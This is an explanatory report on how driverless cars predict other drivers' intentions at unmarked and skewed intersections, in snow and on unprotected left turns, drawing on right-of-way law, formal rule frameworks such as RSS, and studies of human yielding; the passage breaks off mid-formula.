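# How autonomous vehicles predict other drivers at unmarked and skewed intersections, in snow and in dense city traffic

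## How a driverless car decides, and three situations that test it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Its most visible use is the robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. This report often refers to two operators, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, and Zoox, which Amazon owns. For most of a trip, signals, signs and painted lines determine who goes first. Where these are missing, covered by snow or don't produce an order that people follow, human drivers work out the order by watching one another. A driverless car has to estimate what each of those drivers is about to do while they are guessing what the car will do.

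The operational design domain of such a system is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather in which engineers designed it to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and adds that the limits can include the presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. A domain can be much narrower than that of a robotaxi on city streets. The ISO vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system designed only for access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

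When a car cannot continue its trip safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The *Waymo Safety Report* (Waymo, 2020) gives a sudden snowstorm as an example of a change that the software should detect and respond to by stopping safely until conditions improve. Operators also enforce limits by hand. On 23 November 2026 Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of heavy rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026); several of its taxis had stalled in the rain the week before. Weather limits are fairly easy to set because people can measure the weather or read a forecast. It is harder to set a limit based on doubt about another driver, because two cars can meet on a dry, sunny, fully mapped street, well inside the domain, with neither able to tell which will go.

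### From the sensors to the steering

Suppose a driverless car is approaching an unmarked intersection, a residential crossroads where no signals, signs or markings assign priority (traffic engineers call it "uncontrolled"). The car is 45 metres away and travelling at 25 miles an hour, or about 11 metres a second. A second car, driven by a person, is approaching from the right at the same distance and speed. Unless one of them slows down, both will reach the intersection in about four seconds.

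*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes classical driverless-car software as a chain of modules, each of which feeds the next. Sensing comes first. Cameras supply images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, radar measures distance and speed, and wheel and motion sensors record the car's own movement. The software has not yet identified any cars or kerbs in this raw data.

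A mapping and localization module compares the raw data with a stored map to work out the vehicle's exact position and heading. In 2020, Waymo said that its maps included kerbs, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs, and that its cars located themselves by matching live sensor readings against these features instead of relying on GPS. At this crossroads, the map shows the shape of the two streets but no stop line, because there isn't one.

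Perception then detects the second car, classifies it as a car, and estimates its position, speed and heading. Tracking links these detections into a short history, which shows that the car has just slowed from 11 metres a second to 9. Waymo (2021), in a handbook on its perception software, also described tracking objects while they are hidden from view. If a car disappears behind a truck, the software keeps a record that it may still be there.

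The next module uses this list of road users, their states and the map to make a trajectory prediction, which estimates the positions another road user will occupy over the next few seconds, usually as several candidate paths with probabilities. *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, an undated Amazon Science article, describes how Zoox's software does this. The software draws the scene as a top-down image with the robotaxi at the centre. The image has about 60 layers, compared with a photograph's three colour layers, and one might record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. A neural network turns the image into a probability distribution over paths for every moving thing in the scene, up to about 8 seconds ahead, and repeats the calculation every tenth of a second. The output for the second car at the crossroads might be a 60% chance that it stops short,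 a 30% chance that it drives straight through and a 10% chance that it turns.

Each of those paths follows from an intention, which is what a road user is trying to do next, such as yield, go or turn. No sensor measures intention, so software infers it from speed, position, heading and what people usually do on roads of that shape. Kai Wang, who directs Zoox's prediction team, told Amazon Science that his team needs no hand-labelled data, because the recordings show where everything moved. This is an advantage for predicting movement, but the recordings capture intention less completely, because a driver who meant to go and braked for a dog moves much like one who meant to give way.

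The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. It uses the weighted predictions, the map and the route to produce a trajectory, a series of positions with a time attached to each. With firm braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour. The planner can therefore delay the decision for the first 24 metres, a little over two seconds, in which a system with Zoox's update rate would produce about twenty new predictions. Slowing early allows time for more predictions. But the other driver also notices the car slowing and may speed up, taking it as an invitation to go first. The earlier predictions would then be wrong.

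A strictly one-way chain handles this badly, because the prediction is finished before the planner has chosen an action. Zoox's engineers described work on a loop between the two modules that lets the planner test several actions and get a forecast of how nearby people would adjust to each.

Last, the control module converts the chosen trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Some designs add a further check. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026) describes a separate layer, with its own perception and algorithms, that examines the planned trajectory and intervenes if it looks unsafe. This layer guards against many faults in the main chain, but prediction is still necessary, because checking a path that crosses another car's path requires an assumption about where that car will be.

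### When training merges the stages

A learned driving policy maps sensor data, or a described scene, to driving actions, and engineers train it rather than write it by hand. The usual label, "end-to-end", suggests a single opaque network that turns camera images into steering commands, as early systems did. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that fits current practice better. A system is end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping for a final driving action or motion plan, even if it contains detected objects, maps and predicted paths along the way.

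Their case for merging the modules starts with problems in how separate modules work together. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning. Prediction may generate futures that the planner cannot use, and each hand-over can drop information the sensors captured. At the crossroads, a module that reduces the second car to a box with a speed may discard the driver's wave or turned head. A separate module can pass on such cues, as Zoox's phone layer shows, but only if an engineer thought of them beforehand. Joint training may let the network learn cues that no engineer specified.

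Training commonly has two phases, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. In the first, the network learns to reproduce the steering and speed of competent human drivers, and in doing so picks up some of the conventions by which people merge and yield. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards safe and smooth outcomes in rare cases, many of them synthetic, including complicated negotiations over right of way. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about how far this training generalises. Guan and colleagues are more cautious about the first phase, because once the network departs from what the human drivers did, it can enter states that are rare in its training data, and its errors then compound.

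Companies have moved in this direction in different ways. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single neural network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model whose decoder both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. The model keeps objects and road elements in readable form, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that this is close to how Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe their own systems. All of these descriptions come from the developers, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

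So a driverless car still senses, predicts and plans, even when these functions are not handled by separate programs. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) credits modular designs with interpretability but faults them for passing errors from one stage to the next. A modular system can log the probability it gave to the other car yielding, which an engineer can inspect afterwards, while a network that outputs only steering and acceleration may contain no such number.

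### Three situations

Rotating one of the two streets at the crossroads until they meet at about 50 degrees produces a skewed, or non-orthogonal, intersection with a skew angle (the departure from a right angle) of 40 degrees. The driverless car and the second car are still level with each other, on the two arms that form the narrow angle. To look at the driverless car, the other driver must now turn 65 degrees away from the direction of travel, compared with 45 at a square junction, so the driver is more likely not to have looked. Crossing also takes longer, because a street 7 metres wide measures about 9 metres along the slanted path. A right turn into the street ahead of the driverless car is also harder to tell from going straight on, because it bends by only 50 degrees and the two movements can look much alike until late.

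The second car slows from 25 to 15 miles an hour. Perhaps its driver is giving way, preparing for the turn, or looking for a house number. Where paths conflict, traffic law gives one road user priority by default, called the right of way, but this is weak evidence of what this driver will do. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an early sceptical essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a similar problem near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On a two-way street with room for only one car, one of two drivers who meet has to pull over. An accurate map of the street would not show which one.

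The second situation is a city street after a night of snow. The street has one lane in each direction and a stop line at the corner, but snow covers all the paint. Drivers in both directions are using a single pair of ruts that traffic has worn down the middle, and an oncoming car is in them, 60 metres away. The driverless car's stored map still contains the lanes, and if localization works, the car can position itself in its own lane to within centimetres. The oncoming driver has no such map and steers by the ruts. Prediction software of the kind Zoox described relies partly on how cars normally behave on a given road layout, but drivers here are not following the layout in the map.

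Snow can also keep drivers from doing what they intend. A driver at 25 miles an hour who wants to stop at the corner needs 21 metres on a good surface, but about 63 metres on ice that allows braking of only 1 metre per second squared. So even a system that correctly predicts that a driver intends to yield can be wrong about where the car will end up. Driverless services are only beginning to encounter such streets. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing in snow that November.

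The third situation is an unprotected left, a turn across busy oncoming traffic on a plain green light, without a green arrow. Suppose that oncoming cars pass every three seconds until the light changes, and the turn takes five seconds. Waiting will not produce a long enough gap. A human driver edges forward until someone opposite slows down, then goes. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led the behaviour team at Waymo, said in Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* that the car may have to "politely request" that others yield, without committing itself to the turn. Other drivers may not yield. An oncoming car may also slow for another reason, such as a queue ahead, and a planner that mistakes this for yielding will turn into its path.

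Waymo's 2020 report describes an easier version of the manoeuvre, in which the car has to find a gap before crossing a five-lane intersection at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo's engineers simulated the intersection thousands of times, varying the speed of oncoming vehicles and the timing of the lights, to teach the software to inch forward and slot in behind the passing traffic. This version is easier because a usable gap eventually appears. In dense traffic another driver has to make one, and the driverless car's own movement helps persuade them to do so.

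These scenes differ in road shape, weather and traffic, but in each the car gets too little guidance from signs, markings or signals. The skewed junction has no sign, snow hides the markings, and the green light permits the left turn but doesn't require oncoming drivers to make room for it. Safety therefore depends on reading the other person's behaviour correctly.

### Misreading a driver and other ways to fail

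A driverless car can detect every object around it, follow its planned path exactly, and still crash because its software wrongly predicted what another road user would do. Three recalls by Zoox help to distinguish this fault from similar ones. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Zoox described a fault in how its software predicted the behaviour of cars that creep out of driveways towards the robotaxi's path and then stop. At speeds above 40 miles an hour, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what such a car would do and be unable to avoid a collision.

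A driverless car can also fail to detect a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. Better prediction of other drivers would not have helped with that. The car's own path can be the problem too. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) followed an incident in which a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and crossed partly into the opposing lane.

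Investigators will not always be able to attribute a real crash to perception or prediction alone. If perception puts an approaching car's speed at 9 metres a second when it is really 11, the predicted path will also be wrong, even though the software's model of human behaviour was fine. Hidden vehicles involve both tasks, because perception has to keep a record of the car behind the truck and prediction has to estimate whether it will pull out. With a modular system, an investigator can check the log. If it lists the other vehicle at the right place and speed and the forecast was still wrong, the error was in prediction. With a network that keeps no readable intermediate outputs, the investigator may have to rerun the scene with small changes, moving the other car or altering its speed, and infer from the network's responses which part of the task went wrong.

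## What traffic law says at unmarked and skewed intersections

Traffic law sets a default order for who goes first at many intersections without signs. A driverless car that cannot tell whether another driver will yield can at least work out whether the law requires it. Software can use the law to choose the car's own behaviour and to help predict what the other driver may do. For either purpose, it must apply the rule while the cars are still approaching, but much of the rule's meaning comes from court rulings made years after a crash.

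### Yielding to the right

American states write their own traffic laws, but they can draw on a model law, the Uniform Vehicle Code, last issued in 2000. The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD), which decided to maintain the code's driving rules after the original publisher suspended operations in 2008, reprints them in *2000 UVC Definitions and Chapter 11 (Rules of the Road)* (2021). Under section 11-401, when two vehicles approach or enter an intersection from different streets at "approximately the same time", the driver on the left must yield to the vehicle on the right. Under section 11-402, a driver turning left must yield to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be "an immediate hazard". The sections don't define either phrase in seconds or metres.

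The wording varies by state. The New York State Senate's *Vehicle approaching or entering intersection* (2014) gives priority to a vehicle already in the intersection, and to the vehicle on the right only when two enter at about the same time. California's *Vehicle Code section 21800* omits "approximately" before "the same time" and gives priority to the vehicle on the driver's "immediate right". It also makes a driver on a street that ends at the intersection yield to one on a street that continues. This settles who yields at most T-junctions, but at a fork with three evenly spaced arms it isn't obvious which street continues.

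Courts have had to decide what arriving at "approximately the same time" means. Denning's *Who Has the Right of Way?* reports that North Carolina's supreme court held in 1971 that two vehicles do so when the driver on the left, considering speeds and distances, should reasonably fear a collision unless he waits. A difference of a fraction of a second does not decide the question. Minnesota's supreme court had reached a similar view in 1947, in a case that Illinois Courts' *Motor Vehicles*, a set of model jury instructions, quotes. It held that if the cars would collide by keeping their course and speed, the driver on the left has to yield, even if he would reach the intersection first.

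Illinois courts use a different comparison, instructing the jury to imagine each car driven at a reasonable speed from where it was. The car on the left goes first only if it would enter the intersection and get past the other car's line of travel before the other car entered; otherwise it yields. The instruction does not quote the statute, because the statute's literal terms "are ambiguous, and would only confuse a jury".

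At the crossroads described earlier, the driverless car is on the left. Both cars are 45 metres away at 25 miles an hour, so it has to yield on any of these tests. Suppose instead that the second car is still 45 metres away but has slowed to 15 miles an hour. The driverless car would reach the intersection in 4 seconds and fully clear a 7-metre street about 1.1 seconds later, while the second car would take 6.7 seconds to arrive. They would not collide if both held their speeds, so on a literal reading of the Minnesota test the driverless car could go first. On the Illinois test, it must still yield if 25 miles an hour was a reasonable speed for the second car, because both cars should then have arrived together. It has priority if a blind corner made 15 the reasonable speed.

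A jury can hear evidence about the corner, but the car has about two seconds before it must brake. Illinois courts also tell jurors that having the right of way does not relieve a driver of the duty to take ordinary care, so a car's priority does not by itself justify driving into someone.

An engineer also has to decide whether a place counts as an intersection. Under the Uniform Vehicle Code, the junction of an alley and a street is not an intersection, and a driver entering a road from somewhere that isn't a road, such as a driveway, must yield to everyone on it. Labeling an alley as a street on a map would therefore give a car coming out of it priority that it doesn't legally have.

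### Britain, Germany and the Vienna Convention

Britain has no priority-to-the-right rule to fall back on. Rule 146 of the Highway Code, in the chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to look out for "unmarked junctions where nobody has priority". The chapter opens with the warning that its rules never give anyone the right of way and only advise when to give way to others. A prediction model that has learned from American or German streets to expect the car on the left to wait would have no legal basis for that expectation on a British side road. (People there may still have habits of their own.)

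Much of continental Europe follows the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*. Under Article 18, drivers in countries that drive on the right must yield to vehicles from the right at intersections without other instructions. The treaty also defines giving way, which the American texts above do not. A driver must not carry on if doing so "might compel" others to change speed or direction "abruptly". This definition is useful to engineers because they can calculate the effect it describes. If the driverless car pulls out when the second car is 30 metres from the crossing point and doing 25 miles an hour, the second driver has to brake at about 2 metres per second squared to stop short. At 20 metres, the driver has to brake at about 3 metres per second squared. The treaty has no threshold for "abruptly", so someone has to choose one, and it doesn't specify how likely the hard braking must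 be to meet the "might" condition.

Germany has the same default, known as right before left. *Analysis and Simulation of Driving Behavior at Inner City Intersections* (Weinreuter, Strelau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule is common on streets with low or medium traffic. Unlike the American code, German law also covers drivers who give up their priority. Under section 11 of the German road traffic regulations, a person with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires, and others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with that person.

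### When everyone has to wait for someone

If four cars reach an unmarked crossroads together, one from each direction and all going straight, each has another car on its right, so each must yield and none may go. With three cars, one has no car on its right and can go, which frees the next.

The Uniform Vehicle Code's rule mentions only two vehicles, so a lawyer might argue that it does not cover the four-car case. Applying it to each pair in turn again requires every driver to yield to the one on the right. The Utah Code's *Right-of-Way* leaves less room for that argument because it applies the rule whenever "more than one vehicle" arrives at approximately the same time (it also covers signals that have stopped working). All four Utah drivers must therefore yield to another driver, and the provision does not specify who goes first.

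At a T-junction, the rule for left turns can create a deadlock with only three cars, each required to yield to another. Suppose one car is going straight along the main street from the west, a car from the east wants to turn left into the side street, and a car from the side street wants to turn left onto the main street. The car from the west must yield to the side-street car, which is on its right. The side-street car must yield to the car from the east for the same reason. The car from the east must yield to the car from the west because it is turning left across oncoming traffic.

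In Germany, drivers resolve a deadlock by reaching an understanding with each other. Weinreuter and colleagues point out that a driverless car must therefore interpret human behaviour and act on a prediction that may be unreliable. The law relies on people understanding signals such as a wave, but software needs a criterion for what counts as an understanding, such as whether it is enough that the other car has stood still for two seconds. Their decision algorithm for T-junctions uses only the observable positions, speeds and accelerations of other vehicles. For deadlocks, it also draws on a finding that people prefer not to go first, which describes how drivers behave and is not a legal rule. The algorithm handled every situation in their simulation safely, but this does not establish that real drivers would interpret the car's movements as intended.

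### What a slanted crossing changes

When two streets cross at 90 degrees, it is clear which car is on the right. On the narrow side of the 50-degree crossing, the cars' headings differ by only 50 degrees, so the encounter resembles a merge. On the wide side they differ by 130 degrees, and each driver sees a car coming almost head-on. The angle can affect who must yield. In North Carolina, as Denning explains, priority to the right does not apply between vehicles travelling in opposite directions. Either may go straight on or turn right, and a driver turning left must yield. The state's rule sets no angle at which a car stops being "on the right" and becomes "opposite". Most people would probably still call a car at 130 degrees crossing traffic, but they might not at 165. Two drivers who classify the same meeting differently can each believe that the other has to wait.

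The edge of a skewed intersection is also less definite. The Uniform Vehicle Code defines the intersection of streets that meet at or near right angles as the area inside the extended kerb lines, but for streets that join at any other angle, it is the area in which vehicles from the different streets "may come in conflict". An engineer can draw extended kerb lines on a map once, whereas the conflict area depends on the paths that cars might take. In New York and California, a vehicle already in the intersection has priority, so a disagreement about where the intersection begins can lead to one about who goes first.

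The driverless car needed 1.1 seconds to clear the other car's line of travel at the square crossing. Its path across the skewed crossing is longer and takes nearly 1.3 seconds, so under the Illinois test it must arrive with a larger lead before it may go ahead of a car on its right.

The angle of a crossing also changes sight lines. If both cars are 45 metres from the middle of a square crossing, the line between them passes 32 metres from the middle. On the narrow side of the 50-degree crossing, it passes 41 metres away, deeper into the corner plot. A house 35 metres from the middle, midway between the streets, leaves the view clear at the square crossing but blocks it at the 50-degree one, even for a driverless car with sensors facing in every direction.

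The *Highway Safety Manual* (2010), published by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, estimates how much skew increases crashes. For four-leg intersections on rural two-lane roads, with stop signs on the minor road, it multiplies the expected number of crashes by exp(0.0054 × skew angle in degrees). A skew of 30 degrees gives about 1.18, or 18% more crashes than at an otherwise identical right-angled intersection. The 40-degree skew in the example gives 1.24. But this factor was not fitted to unmarked city junctions, where speeds are lower and no sign assigns priority, and it describes human drivers. It is reasonable to expect skew to make unmarked junctions more dangerous too, but the 24% should not be used in a safety calculation for a robotaxi.

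### A planner that decides by angle

Engineers who want a car to obey priority to the right have to replace "on the right" with something a computer can test. Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields*, published in July, do this with an angle. Their planner numbers the streets leaving the intersection anticlockwise from the one the car is on. It then takes the street by which the car will leave, at angle γₑ, and the next street to that one's right, at angle γₑ₋₁. The threshold lies halfway between them:

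ρₑ = (γₑ + γₑ₋₁) / 2

Any vehicle whose angle around the centre of the intersection is no larger than ρₑ has the right of way over the car. The paper suggests treating near-ties as a reason to yield.

In the 50-degree scene, angles are measured from the driverless car's own street. The second car's street is at 50 degrees and the street straight ahead is at 180, so the threshold for going straight is 115 degrees. The driverless car yields because the second car is below that threshold. If the driverless car were turning left into the street at 230 degrees, the threshold would rise to 205, and it would also yield to oncoming cars, which are at 180. This reproduces the rule for left turns without a separate instruction.

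On the wide side of the same crossing, the street on the right would be at 130 degrees and the threshold at 155. The car there still has right of way, but the margin is 25 degrees instead of 65. The method uses the angle of the car's position rather than its street's, so if the car keeps to the right-hand side of its street, its angle moves towards the threshold as it approaches the centre. The angle would pass the threshold only in the last few metres. The planner also has a second list, of vehicles without priority whose paths may still cross the autonomous car's. This list should then include the other car, if the planner knows which exit its driver is heading for. Costa and colleagues assume that the planner knows this from turn signals or radio messages between vehicles, but in the skewed scene the second driver's exit is one of the unknowns.

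The angle determines which driver is on the right, however skewed the streets are. The method sets the dividing line by definition and does not check whether the other driver would draw it in the same place.

The planner handles "about the same time" separately. It assumes that each relevant vehicle will keep its current speed and computes, for each moment ahead, a number between 0 and 1 for how much that vehicle occupies the conflict zone. The highest of these numbers scales a penalty around the centre of the intersection, so the trajectory with the lowest total penalty slows or stops while the zone is busy and proceeds once it clears. The engineer gives the vague legal phrase a specific meaning by setting two adjustable distances that determine how close a vehicle must be to count.

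The evidence for the method comes from two simulated intersections, an irregular three-way one and a crowded four-way one. In the second, the car waited for three vehicles from its right, then crossed once two others had slowed almost to a stop to give it priority, as the rules require. The planner's settings would also need to change before it could manage the crossroads in the example. It made a new plan every five seconds, and a car at 25 miles an hour covers 56 metres in that time, more than the whole approach. At its braking limit of 0.9 metres per second squared, the car would need 69 metres to stop from that speed. Neither test included a circle of cars waiting for one another. The planner ignores stationary vehicles that must yield to it but not those that have priority, so it might keep waiting for a driver who has stopped to let it through.

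A small experiment suggests that a strict ordering of legal rules can perform badly when drivers and sensors are less reliable. Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025), in *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, compared four ways of advising a driver in 60 simulated scenarios. One followed a fixed order: pedestrians, then earlier arrivals, then the vehicle on the right in a tie, then left-turn conflicts. The other three weighed the possible arrival orders and intentions by probability. The simulated sensors were noisy, and about a third of the scenarios were made deliberately hard by simultaneous arrivals or drivers who ran stops. The fixed order avoided collisions in 61.7% of runs, the others in 93.3% to 98.9%. The size of the gap is unreliable, because the paper's text and table disagree on several results and the researchers wrote the rule-based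 version themselves as a baseline. It is still plausible that the fixed order would do worse, since a tie-breaking rule helps little if the sensors misjudge which vehicles tied.

### Rules that a computer can check

Several groups have tried to write traffic rules in a form that software can test. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues translate German intersection rules into a logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "until". In simplified form, the priority-to-the-right rule becomes "always, if a vehicle with priority is near, the car stays out of the intersection until that vehicle has passed". A program can then check whether any recorded or planned trajectory satisfies the rule. The translation specifies how the conditions combine and in what order events must happen, which legal prose often leaves vague.

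It doesn't settle what "near" means. Someone has to define each basic term, including how hard a vehicle with priority may have to brake before the car has failed to yield. Maierhofer and colleagues turn the vague terms into measurable conditions with explicit parameters, which lawyers and engineers can inspect and change. I think this is a fair answer to the objection that the judgement is hidden, though someone still has to make it.

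The logic also doesn't resolve deadlocks. A car must stay out of the intersection while a vehicle with priority is near, and it can comply by never moving. All four cars at the crossroads can therefore follow the rule and remain stuck.

Ranking the rules lets a car break a minor one when it cannot satisfy them all. Andrea Censi and colleagues, then at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a score for how badly an outcome violates it. Avoiding a collision would rank above yielding, for instance, and yielding above making progress. The planner compares possible trajectories on the higher-ranked rules first.

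Whether this gets the four cars moving depends on how the engineer scores a failure to yield. If entering before the car on the right always counts as a violation, progress ranks too low to justify going first, and everyone waits. If the score measures how hard the other car has to brake, going first past three stationary cars may incur almost no penalty. The ranking does not determine which score to use. Censi and colleagues accept that law, ethics and local culture leave conflicts and ambiguities. Their rulebooks need only a partial order, so developers can leave some priorities open and add detail for a particular place later, using operations that preserve the constraints already set.

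Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, concentrates on avoiding blame for a crash. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One of its principles is that right of way is given, not taken. If another driver who should yield doesn't, the car with priority must still brake when it can. The Highway Code and the Illinois duty of ordinary care point the same way, but RSS attaches formulas to the idea. It assumes that a car might accelerate at a rate *a* throughout its response time *ρ* before braking at a rate *b*. From speed *v*, the distance it needs to stop is then:

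vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

At 25 miles an hour, with *a* at 2 and *b* at 3 metres per second squared, the driverless car needs about 31 metres to stop if its response time is half a second, and about 41 if it is a full second. If the car starts 45 metres away, it can therefore travel 14 metres while waiting for better evidence about the other driver with the shorter response time, but only 4 with the longer one.

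RSS therefore determines when a car must respond, once someone has set the numbers in its formulas and established who has priority. The RSS paper proposes that regulators set those numbers, so that society decides openly how cautious a car has to be. A separate driving policy chooses among the manoeuvres that the formulas allow, including whether to move first in a four-way tie.

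## How human drivers settle who goes first

Traffic law can leave four drivers at an unmarked crossroads all waiting for one another, or two drivers unsure which of them arrived first. Drivers usually settle who goes first within seconds by changing how their cars move and watching how the others respond.

### What a car's movement tells other drivers

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, studies how people coordinate in traffic. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), he describes five things that drivers combine to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

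A driver's speed is usually the first sign of whether they will yield. In the crossroads example, a driver who means to stop can wait until about 21 metres away to brake, and until then looks the same as a driver who means to go. A driver who starts slowing at 40 metres gives others some indication of the intent to stop about two seconds sooner.

Where a driver stops also affects who goes first. A driver who pulls away gently from a stop, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 2.2 seconds to reach the other street from 5 metres back, but only 1 second from 1 metre back. Stopping well back therefore gives the other driver more than a second's head start, which makes it a fairly convincing offer to let them go first. Creeping forward removes that head start and is often a request to go next, but a driver may also creep forward just to see past a parked van.

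Some of these movements are signals, made for somebody else to see. A wave is the clearest example because it has no other use. Other movements only reveal an intention. A driver who brakes for a junction may not have noticed anyone, yet a second driver can still infer that the car is going to stop. If the first driver brakes earlier than necessary to make that intention obvious, the braking is also a signal. For prediction, the distinction matters most with gestures, because the software has to determine whom a wave is for. It is less useful to engineers designing the driverless car's own movements, because people will read meaning into the car's hesitations even if nobody intended them as signals.

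Researchers can find out how much of a driver's slowing is a response to someone else by comparing it with how drivers slow when nobody is there. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) used overhead recordings from Aachen, Germany, with drivers who met no one as the baseline. It measured yielding to pedestrians and cyclists by the time over which drivers reduced their speed. The site had a zebra crossing beside the junction, so the law was clearer there than at an unmarked crossroads, but the method would work at either. The method can isolate the slowing that another person caused, but it can't show whether the driver meant that person to notice.

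Gestures have their own social rules. In *Sharing social space with strangers*, an analysis of ten focus groups on driving etiquette, participants mentioned "giving the wave" to acknowledge another driver. They expected courtesy to be mutual, and how much they expected depended on the situation. A wave inviting someone to go can settle a deadlock if the intended person sees it, but a wave of thanks comes after the other driver has given way, so it can't help predict that decision.

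### What drivers report and what they do

Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked 1,276 Swedish drivers aged 18 to 74 how often they would yield in ten hypothetical crossings. They told the drivers that neither road was a major road, so the correct answer was always to yield to traffic from the right. The direction the other car came from strongly affected the answers, but so did the other driver's behaviour and the breadth of the roads, neither of which is part of the rule. The effect of breadth may be because a broad street feels like a main road to the people driving on it. A driverless car coming out of a narrow street on the right should then predict a lower chance that a driver on the broad one will stop, even though the car has the right of way.

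The drivers also fell into four groups. Some reported that they rarely yielded, some that they always did, and some that they followed the right-hand rule most of the time. The rest varied from one intersection to the next. If half the drivers on a street always yield and half never do, a prediction model that learns the average will forecast a 50% chance of yielding, which matches the overall rate but is wrong for every driver. The model has to infer each driver's type from a few seconds of movement.

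People answering a questionnaire have time to think and no other car to watch, and they may describe the driver they would like to be. In her doctoral thesis, *Driver Interaction*, Björklund (2005) added a small field study of intersections and roundabouts, partly to check how valid such self-reports are. She again concluded that drivers supplement the formal rules with informal ones based on road design and other people's behaviour.

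A legal duty to yield doesn't always predict what a driver will do, even where signs and road markings make it clear. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* (2007) reports preliminary results from 25 crossings in Swedish cities, each observed for six hours. Where signs and markings required drivers to yield to cyclists, 30% did not. People may treat a bicycle differently from a car that could damage theirs, so the figure doesn't carry over to two cars at a crossroads.

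*Intersection Complexity and Its Influence on Human Drivers* (Weinreuter, Strelau and colleagues, 2022) reports a driving study by the Karlsruhe group whose algorithm for T-junctions appeared earlier. In the study, 34 people drove an instrumented car around a 22-kilometre course through the inner city while an instructor in the back gave directions. The analysis covers 1,818 passes through 13 T-junctions and 565 through four crossroads, all under the priority-to-the-right rule. A laser scanner on the roof recorded the other traffic, the pedestrians and whatever blocked the view.

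The researchers described each approach by three numbers. One is the lowest speed the driver reached, and another is that speed as a fraction of the speed at the start of the approach. The third, the commit distance, is the most useful here. It is the greatest distance *d* from the centre of the junction at which the driver could no longer stop before the centre:

d < vt + v² / 2b

Here *v* is the speed at that distance, *t* is a reaction time of 1 second and *b* is a hard braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. A driver who holds 25 miles an hour is committed about 22 metres from the centre, while one who has slowed to 15 isn't committed until about 10 metres. Slowing down therefore suggests that the driver will yield, but it also lets the driver put off the decision. If two drivers both slow to see what the other will do, each gives the other less information about their intentions,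 and they can arrive at the corner without having settled who goes first.

The commit distance describes the car's physics and is only weak evidence of what the driver is thinking. A driver may have decided to go while still 40 metres away, or may be committed without having noticed the other car.

Weinreuter and colleagues found that the arm by which a driver entered and the direction of the turn both had a significant effect on these numbers. They could also predict typical behaviour from a description of the junction, including its width, its sight lines and the traffic present. According to their later chapter, they trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the passes. Splitting the data by pass would normally leave the same junctions in both the training and the test sets, so good results would not establish that the models work at new junctions.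 The participants were also young, 28 on average, and knew they were being recorded.

The researchers staged a deadlock in which two instructed drivers met each participant at a T-junction, but they left those passes out of this analysis. The results are therefore more informative about how people approach ordinary junctions than about how they resolve a deadlock.

### Working out who arrived first

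At an American all-way stop, every driver has a stop sign and the order depends mainly on who arrived first. Drivers have to agree on an order, as they do at an unmarked intersection, and software needs a definition of arrival to work out that order. For *Situation Understanding at Stop Intersections* (2014), a master's thesis for ETH Zurich written at Berkeley, Thierry Wyder parked a car with laser scanners beside several junctions and tracked the traffic. Drivers reached their lowest speed anywhere from 3 metres before the stop line to 1 metre beyond it. Many never stopped at all, and Wyder cites earlier research in which 65% of stops were rolling stops. Software therefore couldn't reliably time arrivals by when a car passes a fixed point on the road or when its speed reaches zero.

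He instead predicted when each car would cross the line. His model takes the car's current position *x*, measured from the line, and its speed *v*, and assumes that it accelerates or brakes according to

dv/dt = −1.57x − 1.78v

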